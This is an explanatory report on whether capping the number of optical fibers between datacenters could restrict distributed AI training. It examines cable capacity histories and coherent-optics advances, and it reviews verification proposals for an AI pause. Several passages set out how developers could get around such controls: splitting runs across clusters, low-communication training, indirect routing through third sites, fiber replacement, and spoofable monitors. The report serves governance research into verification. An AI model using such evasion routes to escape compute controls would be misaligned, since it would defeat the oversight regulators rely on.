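# Rising capacity per optical fiber and limits on the number of fibers between AI datacenters

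## What a limit on fibers between AI datacenters would restrict

An optical fiber is a thin strand of glass that guides light, and fibers carry most traffic between distant datacenters. A fiber cap would be a legal limit on how many fibers may connect two sites. A government could impose one at home, or several governments could agree on one by treaty, to stop developers from training a very large AI model across several datacenters that each stay under a size limit. But a fiber's capacity depends heavily on the equipment at its ends, which keeps improving, so a fixed cap would allow more traffic every few years. How fast that happens, and whether a different rule would work better, depends mostly on optical engineering.

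### Why a limit on compute leads to a limit on links

Many proposals for controlling AI development start from compute, meaning the number and power of the chips in one place. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), by the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes one of them. MIRI is a nonprofit whose researchers have proposed an international halt to the riskiest AI development. Under the proposed agreement, states would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 datacenter chips.

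Such a threshold applies to one cluster at a time, so a developer has a reason to build several smaller clusters and run them as one. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that regulators may eventually need rules for systems of several clusters, possibly in different countries, and that even counting the clusters in a run could be hard. Developers also have commercial reasons to split runs. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) describes training across several datacenters as increasingly common, and *PowerScale* (2026) gives Microsoft's "AI superfactory" as an industrial example.

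The links between datacenters are a possible point of control because a joint training run needs so much traffic. In data parallelism, the simplest way to split a run, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the training data. At each step, every copy computes a gradient, a list of small corrections with one entry for each of the model's parameters. The copies must average their gradients before the next step, or they become different models. Inference, the work of answering users with a finished model, needs no such exchange because each copy can answer questions on its own.

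Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, compare the bandwidth needed for training and for text inference, using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, one gradient is about 810 gigabytes. Meta did most of the training in pods of 128 chips, with one copy of the model per pod, and each step took about 6.2 seconds. Each pod therefore had to send and receive roughly 131 gigabytes a second, or about one terabit (a trillion bits) a second in each direction. The same pod doing text inference would need about 85 kilobytes a second, so training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth.

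On a narrow link, chips spend more time waiting for this traffic. Scher and Thiergart estimate that if the exchange took 60 seconds instead of being almost instant, training would take about ten times as long, with the chips idle for most of it. *ScaleAcross* (2026) describes the same bottleneck on links between distant sites, which have less bandwidth and longer delays than links inside a building.

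Delay is a separate obstacle, since light takes about five microseconds to travel through a kilometer of glass. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026) simulates two linked datacenters up to 1,000 kilometers apart to study how that delay leaves chips idle. A fiber cap can restrict only how much data crosses at once, not how long it takes to arrive over a given distance. Developers can partly get around this restriction with low-communication training methods, in which copies of the model exchange less data, less often.

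### The parts of an optical link

Each end of a long-distance link has a set of transceivers, devices that turn electrical data into light and back. Current long-distance systems use coherent optics, in which the transmitter encodes data in the amplitude, phase and polarization of a laser beam. According to *Super-broadband on-chip continuous spectral translation unlocking coherent optical communications*, the receiver recovers the complete light field, and digital signal processing can then undo some of the distortion the fiber adds, such as the spreading of pulses.

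A typical transceiver produces light of one color, called a wavelength or channel. A multiplexer combines dozens of wavelengths onto a single strand of fiber, and a demultiplexer at the far end separates them again. Operators normally use two strands, one for each direction, and call them a fiber pair.

Light loses about half its power every 15 kilometers in ordinary long-distance fiber, so less than 3 percent remains after 80 kilometers. Operators therefore place amplifiers along the route, in huts on land or in sealed housings on the seabed. The usual amplifier contains fiber doped with the element erbium and boosts every wavelength in its band at once, regardless of the data each one carries. This matters for a fiber cap because an owner can often upgrade a link by replacing only the transceivers at its two ends. Such an upgrade can multiply the traffic and may require no work along the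 route.

Dark fiber is a strand with no equipment attached, and a lit strand is one in service. Digging the trench costs far more than adding strands to the cable, so builders tend to lay many more strands than they need at first. A company can lease some of the dark strands and attach its own equipment. A fiber's lit capacity is how much data it can carry with the equipment now installed on it, and its headroom is how much more it could carry with the best equipment on sale.

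A limit on fibers would have to specify whether dark (unlit) strands count. If they don't, an operator can light a spare strand without laying new cable, as long as the route has amplifiers for it. If they do, many existing cables may exceed the limit when it takes effect, and someone would have to cut or seal the extra strands.

### How much traffic one fiber pair permits

Four quantities determine the traffic that a set of fibers can carry in each direction:

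**traffic each way = fiber pairs × cores per fiber × usable spectrum × spectral efficiency**

A core is a light path inside the strand, and ordinary fiber has one. Usable spectrum is the width of the band of light frequencies that the amplifiers and transceivers can handle, measured in terahertz (trillions of hertz). *Maximizing the optical network capacity* defines spectral efficiency as total capacity divided by the transmission's bandwidth, measured in bits per second per hertz.

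An early coherent system carried 96 wavelengths of 100 gigabits per second each, in 4.8 terahertz of spectrum. Each wavelength had a slot 50 gigahertz wide, so the spectral efficiency was 100 ÷ 50 = 2 bits per second per hertz. For one pair of single-core fibers:

1 × 1 × 4.8 THz × 2 b/s/Hz = 9.6 Tb/s each way

That capacity is already large relative to the needs of a training run. A Llama-sized gradient of 810 gigabytes, or about 6.5 terabits, would cross this pair in 0.7 seconds, while a training step takes 6.2 seconds. This assumes that each site first adds up the gradients of its own pods and sends only the total. Two sites joined by a single pair could therefore train such a model together and lose little time to bandwidth. With ten times as many parameters and the same step time, the exchange would take nearly seven seconds, longer than the step itself, and a cap of one pair would begin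 to slow training. Doubling the pair's capacity would cut the exchange to about three and a half seconds, which is again shorter than the step.

A fiber cap limits only the first of the four factors. *New optical fibres for high-capacity optical communications*, a review of ways to raise the capacity of a fiber, gives some idea of how much the others can grow. Its formula is nearly the same as the one above, but it counts the two polarizations of light separately instead of including them in spectral efficiency. For standard single-core fiber, the review uses about 10 terahertz of spectrum and 5 to 10 bits per second per hertz in each polarization, which gives 100 to 200 terabits per second. Its forecast for commercial systems was about 50 terabits per second, because of practical and economic constraints. That is still five times the capacity of the early coherent system, which used the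 same kind of single-core fiber.

### Existing proposals limit bits per second

Limits on the links between AI chips are fairly common in proposals for AI treaties. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, five of which restrict bandwidth or latency. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists "interconnect limits" and kill-switches on chips among the controls that a regulator could apply at a datacenter.

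The idea comes from the "Fixed Set" that Kulp and colleagues proposed in 2024. As O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues describe it, a manufacturer or integrator would assemble chips into a pod. Chips in the pod could exchange data freely but would have only a very low-bandwidth connection to anything outside it. The same researchers also describe a looser variant, an adjustable cap, in which each chip checks the cryptographic identity of the chips it connects to and a regulator can raise or lower the number of chips allowed to connect.

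Scher and Thiergart worked out how low a bandwidth limit would have to be to block training by someone trying to evade it, while still allowing inference, which needs 85 kilobytes a second per pod. They assumed the evader sends a hundred times less data per exchange and exchanges data a hundred times less often, which cuts the bandwidth needed for training from 131 gigabytes a second to about 13 megabytes a second. They suggested an illustrative limit of one megabit per second in each direction, which would slow even that training run by a factor of about a hundred.

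*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026), published in July by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, reports a test of the mechanism on real hardware. Sarbakysh and Moskvin linked two nodes (servers), each with two Nvidia A100 chips, and measured the traffic between them. Standard training produced 2 to 3 gigabytes per second. Text inference averaged around 10 kilobytes per second, and image generation, the heaviest inference job, peaked at about 700 kilobytes per second. They suggest a threshold of 1 to 10 megabits per second between nodes, and conclude that a hard limit of one megabyte (8 megabits) per second would prevent their training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. Loading a model onto the chips also exceeded that limit, so a working rule would need an exception for it. They acknowledge that four chips are a very small sample of what happens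 in a production cluster, but the gap of five orders of magnitude between training and average text inference leaves room for considerable error.

These limits apply between pods or nodes inside a cluster, while a fiber cap would apply between sites. The comparison below converts the figures to the same unit.

| Traffic in each direction | Megabits per second |
|---|---|
| Text inference, one pod of 128 chips (Scher and Thiergart) | 0.7 |
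| Suggested limit between pods (Scher and Thiergart) | 1 |
| Suggested limit between nodes (Sarbakysh and Moskvin) | 1 to 10 |
| Low-communication training of a Llama-sized model, one pod (Scher and Thiergart) | 105 |
| Standard training of the same model, one pod (Scher and Thiergart) | about 1,050,000 |
| Capacity of one fiber pair, early coherent system | 9,600,000 |

None of the interconnect limits described here is a limit on the number of fibers. The closest is Scher and Thiergart's remark that plugging and unplugging cables would work as a crude way to enforce their limit, though perhaps not a lasting one. Koopmanschap and Barten's broad category of "bandwidth/latency restrictions" could include a limit on fiber count, so someone may already have proposed one. The fiber cap is best treated as a possible design.

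### Why count strands at all

An inspector can count fiber strands where the cables enter a building, without access to the operator's software and without learning anything about the data. By contrast, Sarbakysh and Moskvin call the monitor they built "trivially spoofable" because it runs on the hardware of the company under inspection. Adding strands on a new route requires rights of way, construction permits and a trench, which takes months at best and is hard to do in secret. Leasing existing strands leaves a record in contracts. A regulator could check those records against the count at the building, and would usually learn of a planned cable well before it carried any traffic.

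The number of fibers is therefore easy to verify, but it is a poor guide to how much traffic they carry. One early coherent pair carries 9.6 million times the one megabit per second that Scher and Thiergart suggest as a limit. Their limit applies to each pod, however, and a large site has many pods. A site with 100,000 chips would have about 780 pods of 128 chips, which together could send 780 megabits per second. A single pair still carries about 12,000 times that. Even a cap of one pair, the smallest that allows any connection, is far too loose to serve as an interconnect limit. At most it could slow a joint run that exchanges full gradients of a very large model at every step.

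Datacenters could also get around a limit on the fibers between them by sending traffic indirectly, regardless of how much each fiber can carry. They need outside connections to serve their customers, so two sites joined by a single fiber pair could send further traffic through a third site or over a commercial network that both already use. The limit would have to cover those routes too, where the fibers also carry other users' traffic.

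## The Southern Cross cable: more capacity on fibers already laid

Southern Cross is a network of two undersea cables that join Australia and New Zealand to the west coast of the United States, by way of Fiji and Hawaii. The first cable entered service in November 2000 and the second in January 2001. Since then the operator has replaced only the equipment on shore, keeping the original fibers and undersea amplifiers. By January 2016 the network could carry 24 times as much data as its original design allowed.

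Southern Cross comes close to a natural experiment for a fiber cap. The number of fiber pairs and cores stayed fixed and the amplifiers limited the usable spectrum, so capacity could grow only by packing more bits into each hertz and by filling parts of the band that the first wavelengths left empty. Comparing an old cable with a newer one mixes several changes, because the newer cable usually has better glass and different amplifiers as well as newer transceivers.

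### Four figures for the starting capacity

Published accounts give the starting capacity as 80, 120, 160 or 240 gigabits per second, and any growth rate depends on which figure is used. The figures seem to describe different things. According to Lightwave's *Southern Cross Cable Network takes Australia to the heart of the Internet*, the original equipment sent 16 wavelengths of 2.5 gigabits per second over each fiber pair, or 40 gigabits per second per pair. The northern cable had four pairs, so it could carry 160 gigabits per second, the figure that *Southern Cross Cable upgrade to add 1 Tbps of capacity* (Bushell-Embling, 2014) gives for each cable.

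*Southern Cross Submarine Network Transformation*, by the network's main equipment supplier, Ciena, puts the original maximum at 240 gigabits per second over both cables. That is the capacity of six pairs, and iTnews' *Southern Cross eyes 6 Tbps capacity* also counts six fibers in the network, presumably meaning pairs. This may be because some stretches have four pairs and others only three, since a route can carry no more from end to end than the stretch with the fewest pairs.

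Budde (2002), in *Southern Cross Cable Network (research discontinued)*, gives a design capacity of 120 gigabits per second, half of Ciena's figure. The two cables form a ring, and the operator can hold half the capacity in reserve so that traffic survives a break in either cable. Budde probably didn't count this reserve. He also expected 240 gigabits per second by early 2003, half of the 480 that the operator reported then.

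The lowest figure is the capacity the operator had installed. Its own history, in Ciena's *Southern Cross Continues To Grow And Innovate*, gives 80 gigabits per second for the whole network in 2001, a third of what the design allowed. The best estimate is therefore a design capacity of 240 gigabits per second, with 80 lit. Scoop's *Another Southern Cross Price Drop* supports the 240 figure, reporting that in January 2013 the operator described a potential of 7 terabits per second as about 30 times its original design capability.

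### Growth from 2001 to 2016

Over the years, the operator has published both the cables' lit capacity and their potential capacity, which is its estimate of what they could carry with the best equipment of the day. The Register's *Southern Cross completes cable upgrade to 100 Gbps* gives both figures for July 2013, just after the operator upgraded every route to wavelengths of 100 gigabits per second.

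| Date | Lit, both cables (Tb/s) | Potential (Tb/s) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 0.08 | 0.24 | Ciena |
| January 2003 | 0.48 | no figure | Ciena |
| About 2011 | 1.2 | at least 6 | iTnews |
| 2012 | 1.6 | no figure | Ciena |
| Early 2013 | 2.0 | at least 7 | Scoop |
| July 2013 | 2.6 | 12 | The Register |
| 2014 | 3.6 | 12 | Bushell-Embling |
| January 2016 | 5.8 | 14 | Ciena |

In the just over 15 years between 2000 and 2016, the cable's lit capacity rose more than 70-fold, doubling every 2.4 years, and its potential capacity rose 58-fold, doubling every 2.6 years. Comparing the 240 gigabits per second the operator could have lit in 2000 with the 5.8 terabits per second it had lit in 2016 understates the growth, because it gives only a 24-fold increase, or a doubling every 3.3 years.

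At its original design capacity, the whole network would have taken 27 seconds to carry a Llama-sized gradient of about 6.5 terabits, more than four times the length of a training step. With the equipment lit in January 2016, the same fibers could carry it in 1.1 seconds, and an inspector counting fibers would not have detected the change. The signal's travel time adds less than a tenth of a second each way.

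The upgrades also came often. The work under way in January 2013 was the eighth major expansion since 2001, and Ross Pfeffer, the operator's sales and marketing director, said that simpler equipment now let the company expand "frequently and rapidly". None of these expansions required a new cable. If governments had reviewed a fiber cap every five years, several expansions would have happened between reviews.

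### Why owners leave capacity unlit

In July 2013 the operator had lit 2.6 of a possible 12 terabits per second. Pfeffer had explained why to iTnews about two years earlier, saying it would be "absolute stupidity" to build a cable out to its full potential, because the same capacity would cost far less later. The company aimed to stay somewhat ahead of its customers. Scoop's *Southern Cross Twins Committed to Ultra Fast Broadband* reports demand growing at 35 percent a year in 2011, and The Register gives 35 to 40 percent for 2013. At those rates demand doubles every 2.1 to 2.3 years, and lit capacity doubled about every 2.2 years from the end of 2010 to January 2016.

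So the lit figures mostly reflect how fast internet traffic grew in Australia and New Zealand. An AI training run, by contrast, can use a large amount of bandwidth as soon as it becomes available. In 2013, an owner with such a need and enough money could have multiplied the network's traffic by 4.6 without laying any fiber. Potential capacity therefore matters more than lit capacity for a fiber cap.

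Many other cables have unused capacity. *2022 Circuit Capacity Data For U.S.-International Submarine Cables*, a report by the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), covers companies that own or lease capacity on cables landing in the United States. At the end of 2022, those companies had activated 45 percent of the capacity they held across the Pacific and 33 percent across the Atlantic. Some of the unused capacity is on unlit fibers. TeleGeography's *Tata TGN-Pacific*, a profile of another Pacific cable, lists 11.7 terabits per second lit in 2024 out of a possible 91.2. The owner had lit three of eight fiber pairs on one leg and four of eight on the other.

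Potential capacity is hard to predict, even for a cable's owner. Southern Cross first expected at most 4.8 terabits per second from its move to 40-gigabit wavelengths, then raised the estimate to at least 6 after tests on part of the network. Pfeffer said that nobody really knows the capacity until the equipment runs on a live cable. By July 2013, with faster transceivers, the estimate had reached 12 terabits per second. A regulator who had based a fiber cap on the 4.8 figure would have been relying on an estimate that was too low by a factor of 2.5 about two years later.

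### After 2016

The record is much less clear for later years. The FCC's *2021 Circuit Capacity Data For U.S.-International Submarine Cables* lists 13.1 terabits per second for the two cables at the end of 2021. The FCC's earlier figures closely match the operator's lit capacity (for 2014, for example, 3.5 terabits per second against the operator's 3.6), but in December 2018 the FCC clarified that operators should report all the capacity on a cable, lit and unlit. The 2021 figure therefore belongs with the potential figures, and it is slightly lower than the 14 terabits per second that the operator claimed in 2016.

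The operator has since added a third cable, Southern Cross NEXT, so its totals no longer cover only the original fibers. *Southern Cross Cables Limited*, an APAC Outlook interview with chief technology officer Dean Veverka, reports that the network delivers over 18 terabits per second and could grow to about 100 across all three cables. NEXT accounts for at least 72 of the 100, which leaves at most 28 for the two older cables. We can't calculate how much the older cables carry now, because the article also gives 18 terabits per second for NEXT alone. The last clear figure for lit capacity on the original fibers is still the one from January 2016.

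If the potential capacity of the old cables was between 13 and 28 terabits per second by the early 2020s, it had doubled every 3.3 to 3.7 years over their whole life. That is slower than up to 2016, when it doubled every 2.6 years. By the FCC's figure, it barely grew after 2013, although the operator may not have updated its estimate. Much of the earlier increase came from the one-time switch to coherent optics in 2012 and 2013, which fit far more data into the same spectrum.

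Outsiders are now less able to settle the question. The operator asked the FCC to keep its 2022 figures confidential, and the FCC's *Non-Substantive Change Request Justification* (2025) records that the agency dropped the cable operator report in August 2025. A regulator would need its own reporting rule to find out how much traffic a fiber cap allowed on such cables.

### The terabit trial ran on a newer cable

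In January 2025 the operator announced the first wavelength of one terabit per second across the Pacific, 400 times the speed of the original wavelengths. Veverka's interview gives the impression that fibers from 2000 carried it, because he described the old cable's 2.5-gigabit wavelengths and then predicted 1,000-gigabit ones by 2024 with no change to the cable or its amplifiers.

The trial almost certainly used NEXT. The notice in Southern Cross Cables' *Latest News* gives a distance of 13,500 kilometers and describes the path as the world's longest single undersea segment. An FCC licensing notice gives 13,483 kilometers for NEXT's main trunk, from Australia to the United States. The old cables are each about 15,000 kilometers long, according to APAC Outlook, and the northern one comes ashore in Fiji and Hawaii, which divides it into shorter segments. The trial therefore doesn't show what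 the original fibers can do. A faster wavelength takes up more spectrum, so its speed alone does not determine the capacity of the whole fiber.

NEXT shows a different weakness in a fiber cap, which is that owners could raise capacity by replacing old fibers. Each of NEXT's four fiber pairs has a design capacity of 18 terabits per second, while the old cables' six pairs can carry 14 in total, or about 2.3 each. The operator plans to retire the old cables in 2030 and is considering a new one on a similar route. If a cap allowed one-for-one replacement, six pairs like those in NEXT could carry 108 terabits per second instead of 14, so the cap would have to cover replacement as well as addition.

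### MAREA: less room on a recent cable

MAREA, a transatlantic cable between Virginia Beach and Bilbao, Spain, is a good test of whether the growth on Southern Cross could happen again, because its owners planned it for coherent optics from the start. Microsoft and Facebook paid for the 6,600-kilometer cable, which was completed in September 2017. Converge Digest's *MAREA redefines the transAtlantic subsea bandwidth equation* (2017) lists eight fiber pairs and an initial design capacity of 160 terabits per second, or 20 per pair.

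Newer equipment soon beat that figure, though not by much. Data Center Dynamics reports a total of 200 terabits per second in 2018. In 2019 the equipment maker Cisco tested its own transceivers on the cable and found that a pair could carry 24.7 terabits per second with an ample safety margin, and 26.4 at most. A team from Facebook and Infinera, another equipment maker, later reached 30 terabits per second per pair, as the scientific society Optica announced ahead of a conference in June 2021. Eight such pairs would carry 240 terabits per second, 1.5 times the original design capacity.

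Commercial figures are lower than the trial record. Telxius, which manages the cable, lists 200 terabits per second in *Marea*, and the operator reported 178 to the FCC for the end of 2021. Owners keep some margin for aging and repairs, so a trial record is closer to an upper limit than to a normal operating level.

In June 2025 Telxius and Ciena sent a single wavelength of 1.3 terabits per second over MAREA, at a spectral efficiency of 7.0 bits per second per hertz, according to Business Wire. If every wavelength reached that efficiency across 4.8 terahertz of spectrum, the width of the early coherent system described above, each fiber pair would carry about 34 terabits per second. MAREA's amplifiers may pass less spectrum than that, and even 34 terabits per second would be only 1.7 times the design capacity after nearly eight years, a doubling time of about ten years. Southern Cross had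 lit 3.6 times its design capacity by the end of 2008, before it had any coherent equipment.

Most of the fibers under a cap written today would already carry coherent signals. So for an undersea route with fixed amplifiers, MAREA is probably a better guide than Southern Cross to how fast rising capacity per fiber would loosen the cap.

### What changes on land

Neither cable is a good guide to routes between datacenters on the same continent. Engineers expect undersea equipment to work untouched for 25 years or more, according to APNIC's *At the bottom of the sea* (2020), so the amplifiers installed with a cable limit its spectrum for as long as it is in service. A land fiber can gain capacity in every way that an undersea fiber can. Because technicians can drive to its amplifiers, the owner can also replace them with models that handle a wider band, or add more of them to shorten the gaps.

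Land routes are also shorter, which leaves a cleaner signal and lets each wavelength carry more data. IEEE ComSoc's *Infinera trial for Telstra InfraCo's intercity fiber project delivered 61.3 Tbps* describes a simulation of the 1,240-kilometer route between Melbourne and Sydney. With the same generation of transceivers that Infinera tried on MAREA, one fiber pair carried 61.3 terabits per second, about twice the MAREA record. The two tests differed in both distance and fiber type, so they can't show how much each factor contributed. But they suggest that a fiber pair on land could carry at least twice as much traffic as one under the Atlantic, before any further upgrade.

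## Coherent wavelengths from 100 gigabits to 1.6 terabits per second

MAREA gained little capacity even though coherent transceivers kept improving. Between 2011 and 2024, makers raised the top speed of a single wavelength from 100 gigabits to 1.6 terabits per second, a factor of 16. But a fiber's capacity in the C-band, the range of infrared light that most long-distance systems use, grew by a factor of four at most. If it had grown as fast as wavelength speed, a cap on the number of fibers would lose most of its effect within a decade. On long routes, the best equipment is already fairly close to a physical limit.

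### How a coherent transceiver works

Older transmitters varied only the brightness of the light. This was the usual method at speeds up to 10 gigabits per second per wavelength (Peter Winzer of Bell Labs, Optics & Photonics News, 2015). In its simplest form, the light is either on or off, so each symbol (each change in the signal) carries one bit.

A coherent transmitter encodes data in the phase and polarization of light as well as its strength. A laser emits a steady beam of one color, and a modulator splits it into two polarizations, beams whose electric fields oscillate at right angles to each other. The two can carry different data through the same fiber. In each polarization, the modulator sets the wave's strength and its phase, the position of its peaks in time. Each symbol is one combination of strength and phase from a fixed set. A set of four combinations gives 2 bits per symbol,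 and a set of 16 gives 4, because 2⁴ = 16.

The receiver must then determine which combination the transmitter sent. A light detector responds only to brightness, so the receiver mixes the incoming light with light from its own laser, tuned to almost the same color. The brightness of the mixture depends on the phase of the incoming wave. Fast converters turn the detector's output into numbers, and a signal-processing chip separates the two polarizations, which rotate as they travel. The chip also tracks the drift between the two lasers.

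Researchers worked on coherent detection in the 1980s, according to Winzer, but dropped it when erbium amplifiers arrived in the early 1990s. It returned in the 2000s, once chips could process the signal fast enough. Today, the chip in Ciena's 1.6-terabit transceiver performs 1,600 trillion operations a second, according to Gazettabyte's *OIF adds a short-reach design to its 1600ZR/ ZR+ portfolio*.

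### The data rate of one wavelength

The receiver always misreads some symbols, so the transmitter adds redundant bits that let the chip find and correct the errors. The useful data rate is therefore:

**rate = symbol rate × bits per symbol × 2 polarizations × (1 − share of bits used for error correction)**

Engineers measure the symbol rate in baud, or symbols per second. A typical wavelength of 100 gigabits per second (100G) runs at about 32 gigabaud with four combinations per polarization, which gives 2 bits per symbol:

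32 × 2 × 2 = 128 Gb/s, of which 28 (22 percent) go to error correction and other overhead, leaving 100 Gb/s

Ciena's 1.6-terabit (1.6T) wavelength runs at 200 gigabaud. To carry 1,600 gigabits per second of useful data, it needs 1,600 ÷ (200 × 2) = 4 bits per symbol after error correction. If the overhead took the same 22 percent, each symbol would have to carry about 5.1 bits before error correction:

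200 × 5.1 × 2 = about 2,050 Gb/s, of which 450 go to overhead, leaving 1,600 Gb/s

The average can be a fraction because the transmitter can use some combinations more often than others, a technique called probabilistic shaping.

1600ZR, a newer standard for small plug-in modules, reaches 1.6 terabits another way, using a faster symbol rate to make up for a simpler signal. It uses about 235 gigabaud and exactly 16 combinations, according to Gazettabyte. That gives 235 × 4 × 2 = 1,880 gigabits per second, with 280 left for overhead.

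Most of the 16-fold increase in data rate per wavelength since 100G came from the symbol rate, which rose 6.25-fold from 32 to 200 gigabaud. Useful bits per symbol rose only 2.56-fold, from about 1.6 to 4. This matters under a cap on the number of fibers because a faster symbol rate, unlike more bits per symbol, takes up more of the fiber's spectrum.

### The generations so far

Coherent transceivers come in two forms. Embedded transceivers go into dedicated transmission equipment and carry the most data per fiber. Pluggable modules fit directly into a router and use less power and space, but usually carry less data in the same spectrum. The Optical Internetworking Forum (OIF), an industry body, writes standards for pluggable modules so that products from different makers work together. Its 400G standard dates from 2020, its 800G standard from 2024 and its 1.6T standard from September 2026.

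The table combines these with makers' data and operators' trials. Many of the dates and symbol rates come from Malik's 2025 Cisco presentation, *Advancements and Applications of Coherent Pluggable Technology in High Bandwidth Transport Networks*. The channel width of the 400G module comes from a data sheet by the router maker Juniper, and the details of Ciena's 1.6T product come from Ciena's Helen Xenos. Years are those of the first product or, for pluggable modules, the standard.

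| Wavelength | Year | Symbol rate (gigabaud) | Channel width (gigahertz) | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100G | 2011 | about 32 | 50 | thousands of km |
| 200G | 2013 | about 32 | 50 | about 1,000 km |
| 400G, pluggable | 2020 | about 60 | 75 or 100 | 120 km |
| 800G, embedded | 2019 (announced) | 95 | at least 95 | about 200 km |
| 1.2T, embedded | 2022 | 140 | about 150 | 1,100 km at a reduced 1 Tb/s |
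| 800G, pluggable | 2024 | up to 131 | 150 | 120 km in the standard, 1,069 km in a trial |
| 1.6T, embedded | 2024 | 200 | 200 | 736 km in a trial |
| 1.6T, pluggable | 2026 | about 235 | at least 235 | 120 km |

The reach figures are not strictly comparable, since some are limits in a standard and others are results of single trials. Reach also depends on how the operator configures the transceiver. Malik reports that Cisco's 400G module reaches 600 to 800 kilometers at 60 gigabaud with a good margin. In a trial between Denver and Chicago, a longer-range version covered 2,253 kilometers at the same data rate, but used 112.5 gigahertz of spectrum. It reached farther partly because it put fewer bits in each symbol and sent more symbols per second, which took up spectrum that could have carried other wavelengths.

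### Why a fiber gains less than a wavelength

A 200-gigabaud signal needs at least 200 gigahertz of spectrum, however much data it carries. The C-band is about 4,800 gigahertz wide, so it has room for fewer wavelengths as their symbol rate rises. According to Gazettabyte, the band fits 96 wavelengths at 100G, 64 at 400G, or 24 at 1.6T. The fiber's capacity is then 9.6, 25.6 or 38.4 terabits per second, respectively. From 100G to 1.6T, the data rate per wavelength rose 16-fold, but the fiber's capacity rose only 4-fold.

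That fourfold gain came from a 2.56-fold rise in useful bits per symbol and a roughly 1.56-fold gain from tighter packing, which multiply to about 4. A 100G signal of 32 gigabaud filled only 64 percent of its 50-gigahertz slot, while a 1.6T signal fills practically all of its slot. Tighter packing can't provide another such gain in the C-band, because hardly any empty space remains between the wavelengths.

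From 2011 to 2024, the top rate per wavelength doubled about every 3.3 years and the top capacity of the C-band every 6.5 years. Both growth rates overstate progress at a fixed distance, because 100G wavelengths could travel thousands of kilometers and 1.6T wavelengths only several hundred. At about 3,000 kilometers, the best demonstrated rate is 1.2 terabits per second per wavelength. If each of these wavelengths takes the usual 200-gigahertz slot, the C-band would carry 28.8 terabits per second, three times its capacity with 100G wavelengths. This corresponds to a doubling time of about nine years.

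Growth has been slower still in the latest generation. In its product announcement, Ciena (2023) claimed twice the top wavelength rate of its 800G generation but only 15 percent better spectral efficiency. Ciena announced the two generations about four years apart, and at 15 percent every four years, capacity would take around 20 years to double. In the same announcement, Ciena credited its coherent equipment with a 20-fold increase in capacity per fiber since 2008, or a doubling every three and a half years. These are the manufacturer's own figures, and it has little reason to understate the improvement.

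Makers still have good reasons to build faster wavelengths. Doubling the rate per wavelength halves the number of transceivers an operator needs for the same traffic, and Ciena promised a 50 percent cut in space and power per bit. *Optimizing Optical Architectures for Cloud and AI Networks* (Xenos, 2026) describes future designs with channels 300 or 400 gigahertz wide. A 400-gigabaud wavelength with today's bits per symbol would carry 3.2 terabits per second, but only 12 would fit in the C-band, so the band's total would remain 38.4 terabits per second. As wavelengths get faster, a limit on the number of transceivers would therefore loosen much more quickly than a limit on the number of fibers.

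A fourfold increase can still matter for training. For a model ten times the size of Llama 3.1 405B, it would shorten the exchange over one fiber pair from nearly seven seconds, slightly longer than a training step, to 1.7 seconds. A limit of one fiber pair that just began to slow such a run in 2011 would therefore have had little effect by 2024 if the sites were within several hundred kilometers of each other.

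### Trials on working networks

In March 2025 the American network operator Lumen and Ciena sent a 1.2-terabit-per-second wavelength over 3,050 kilometers between Denver and Dallas. The signal needed no regeneration, which means converting it to electrical form and retransmitting it along the way. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Lumen and Ciena Transmit 1.2 Tbps Wavelength Service Across 3,050 Kilometers* describes the fiber as ultra-low-loss, so older fiber would probably not do as well. The cities are about 1,070 kilometers apart in a straight line, so the signal must have taken a very indirect route. Before the trial, Ciena's simulations had suggested 800 gigabits per second over 3,000 kilometers, according to Gazettabyte. The ultra-low-loss fiber may explain much of the difference.

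AT&T's trial two weeks earlier was faster but covered a much shorter distance. It sent 1.6 terabits per second over 296 kilometers between Newark and Philadelphia, four times the top speed per wavelength on AT&T's network. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *AT&T sets 1.6 Tbps long distance speed record* reports that the new wavelength carried test traffic from a signal generator and shared the fiber with live customer traffic at 100 and 400 gigabits per second. An owner can therefore upgrade a fiber one wavelength at a time without taking it out of service.

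AT&T called the result a long-distance record, but Ciena and another operator, Arelion, had already sent 1.6 terabits per second over 470 kilometers in Virginia in 2024. Xenos reports that another trial, with Telstra, covered 736 kilometers "with margin to spare". More recently, the Indian operator Constl ran the same equipment on its live network between Mumbai and Pune, according to Telecompaper's *Constl, Ciena achieve 1.6 Tbps on live production network*.

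All of these trials used Ciena's transceivers, and each reported the rate of a single wavelength. They are good evidence that one wavelength can carry 1.6 terabits per second over several hundred kilometers of real fiber, but weaker evidence about a fiber's total capacity, because interference increases when other signals fill the rest of the band.

Most operators still use slower wavelengths. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Dell'Oro*, a summary of figures from the market research firm Dell'Oro, shows that 400G and 800G wavelengths had the highest deployment volumes in the third quarter of 2026. Many fibers could therefore carry considerably more data.

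### The Shannon limit and distortion in glass

The mathematician Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that every communication channel has a maximum rate at which it can carry data with almost no errors. *Nonlinear limits to the information capacity of optical fiber communications* starts from his formula for a channel with random noise:

C = W × log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the capacity in bits per second, W is the width of the spectrum in hertz, and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. Each of the two polarizations is a separate channel, so the spectral efficiency of a fiber is at most 2 × log₂(1 + S/N).

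Capacity grows only with the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, so further gains require much higher ratios. Ciena's 1.6T wavelength carries 8 bits per second per hertz, or 4 in each polarization, and needs a signal at least 15 times as strong as the noise. Carrying 10 bits per second per hertz would need a ratio of at least 31, and carrying 16, twice as many as Ciena's wavelength, would need at least 255.

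The noise comes mainly from the amplifiers, each of which adds some as it strengthens the light. In fiber, a stronger signal overcomes noise only up to a point, because intense light slightly changes the speed at which light travels through the glass. Each wavelength then distorts itself and its neighbors.

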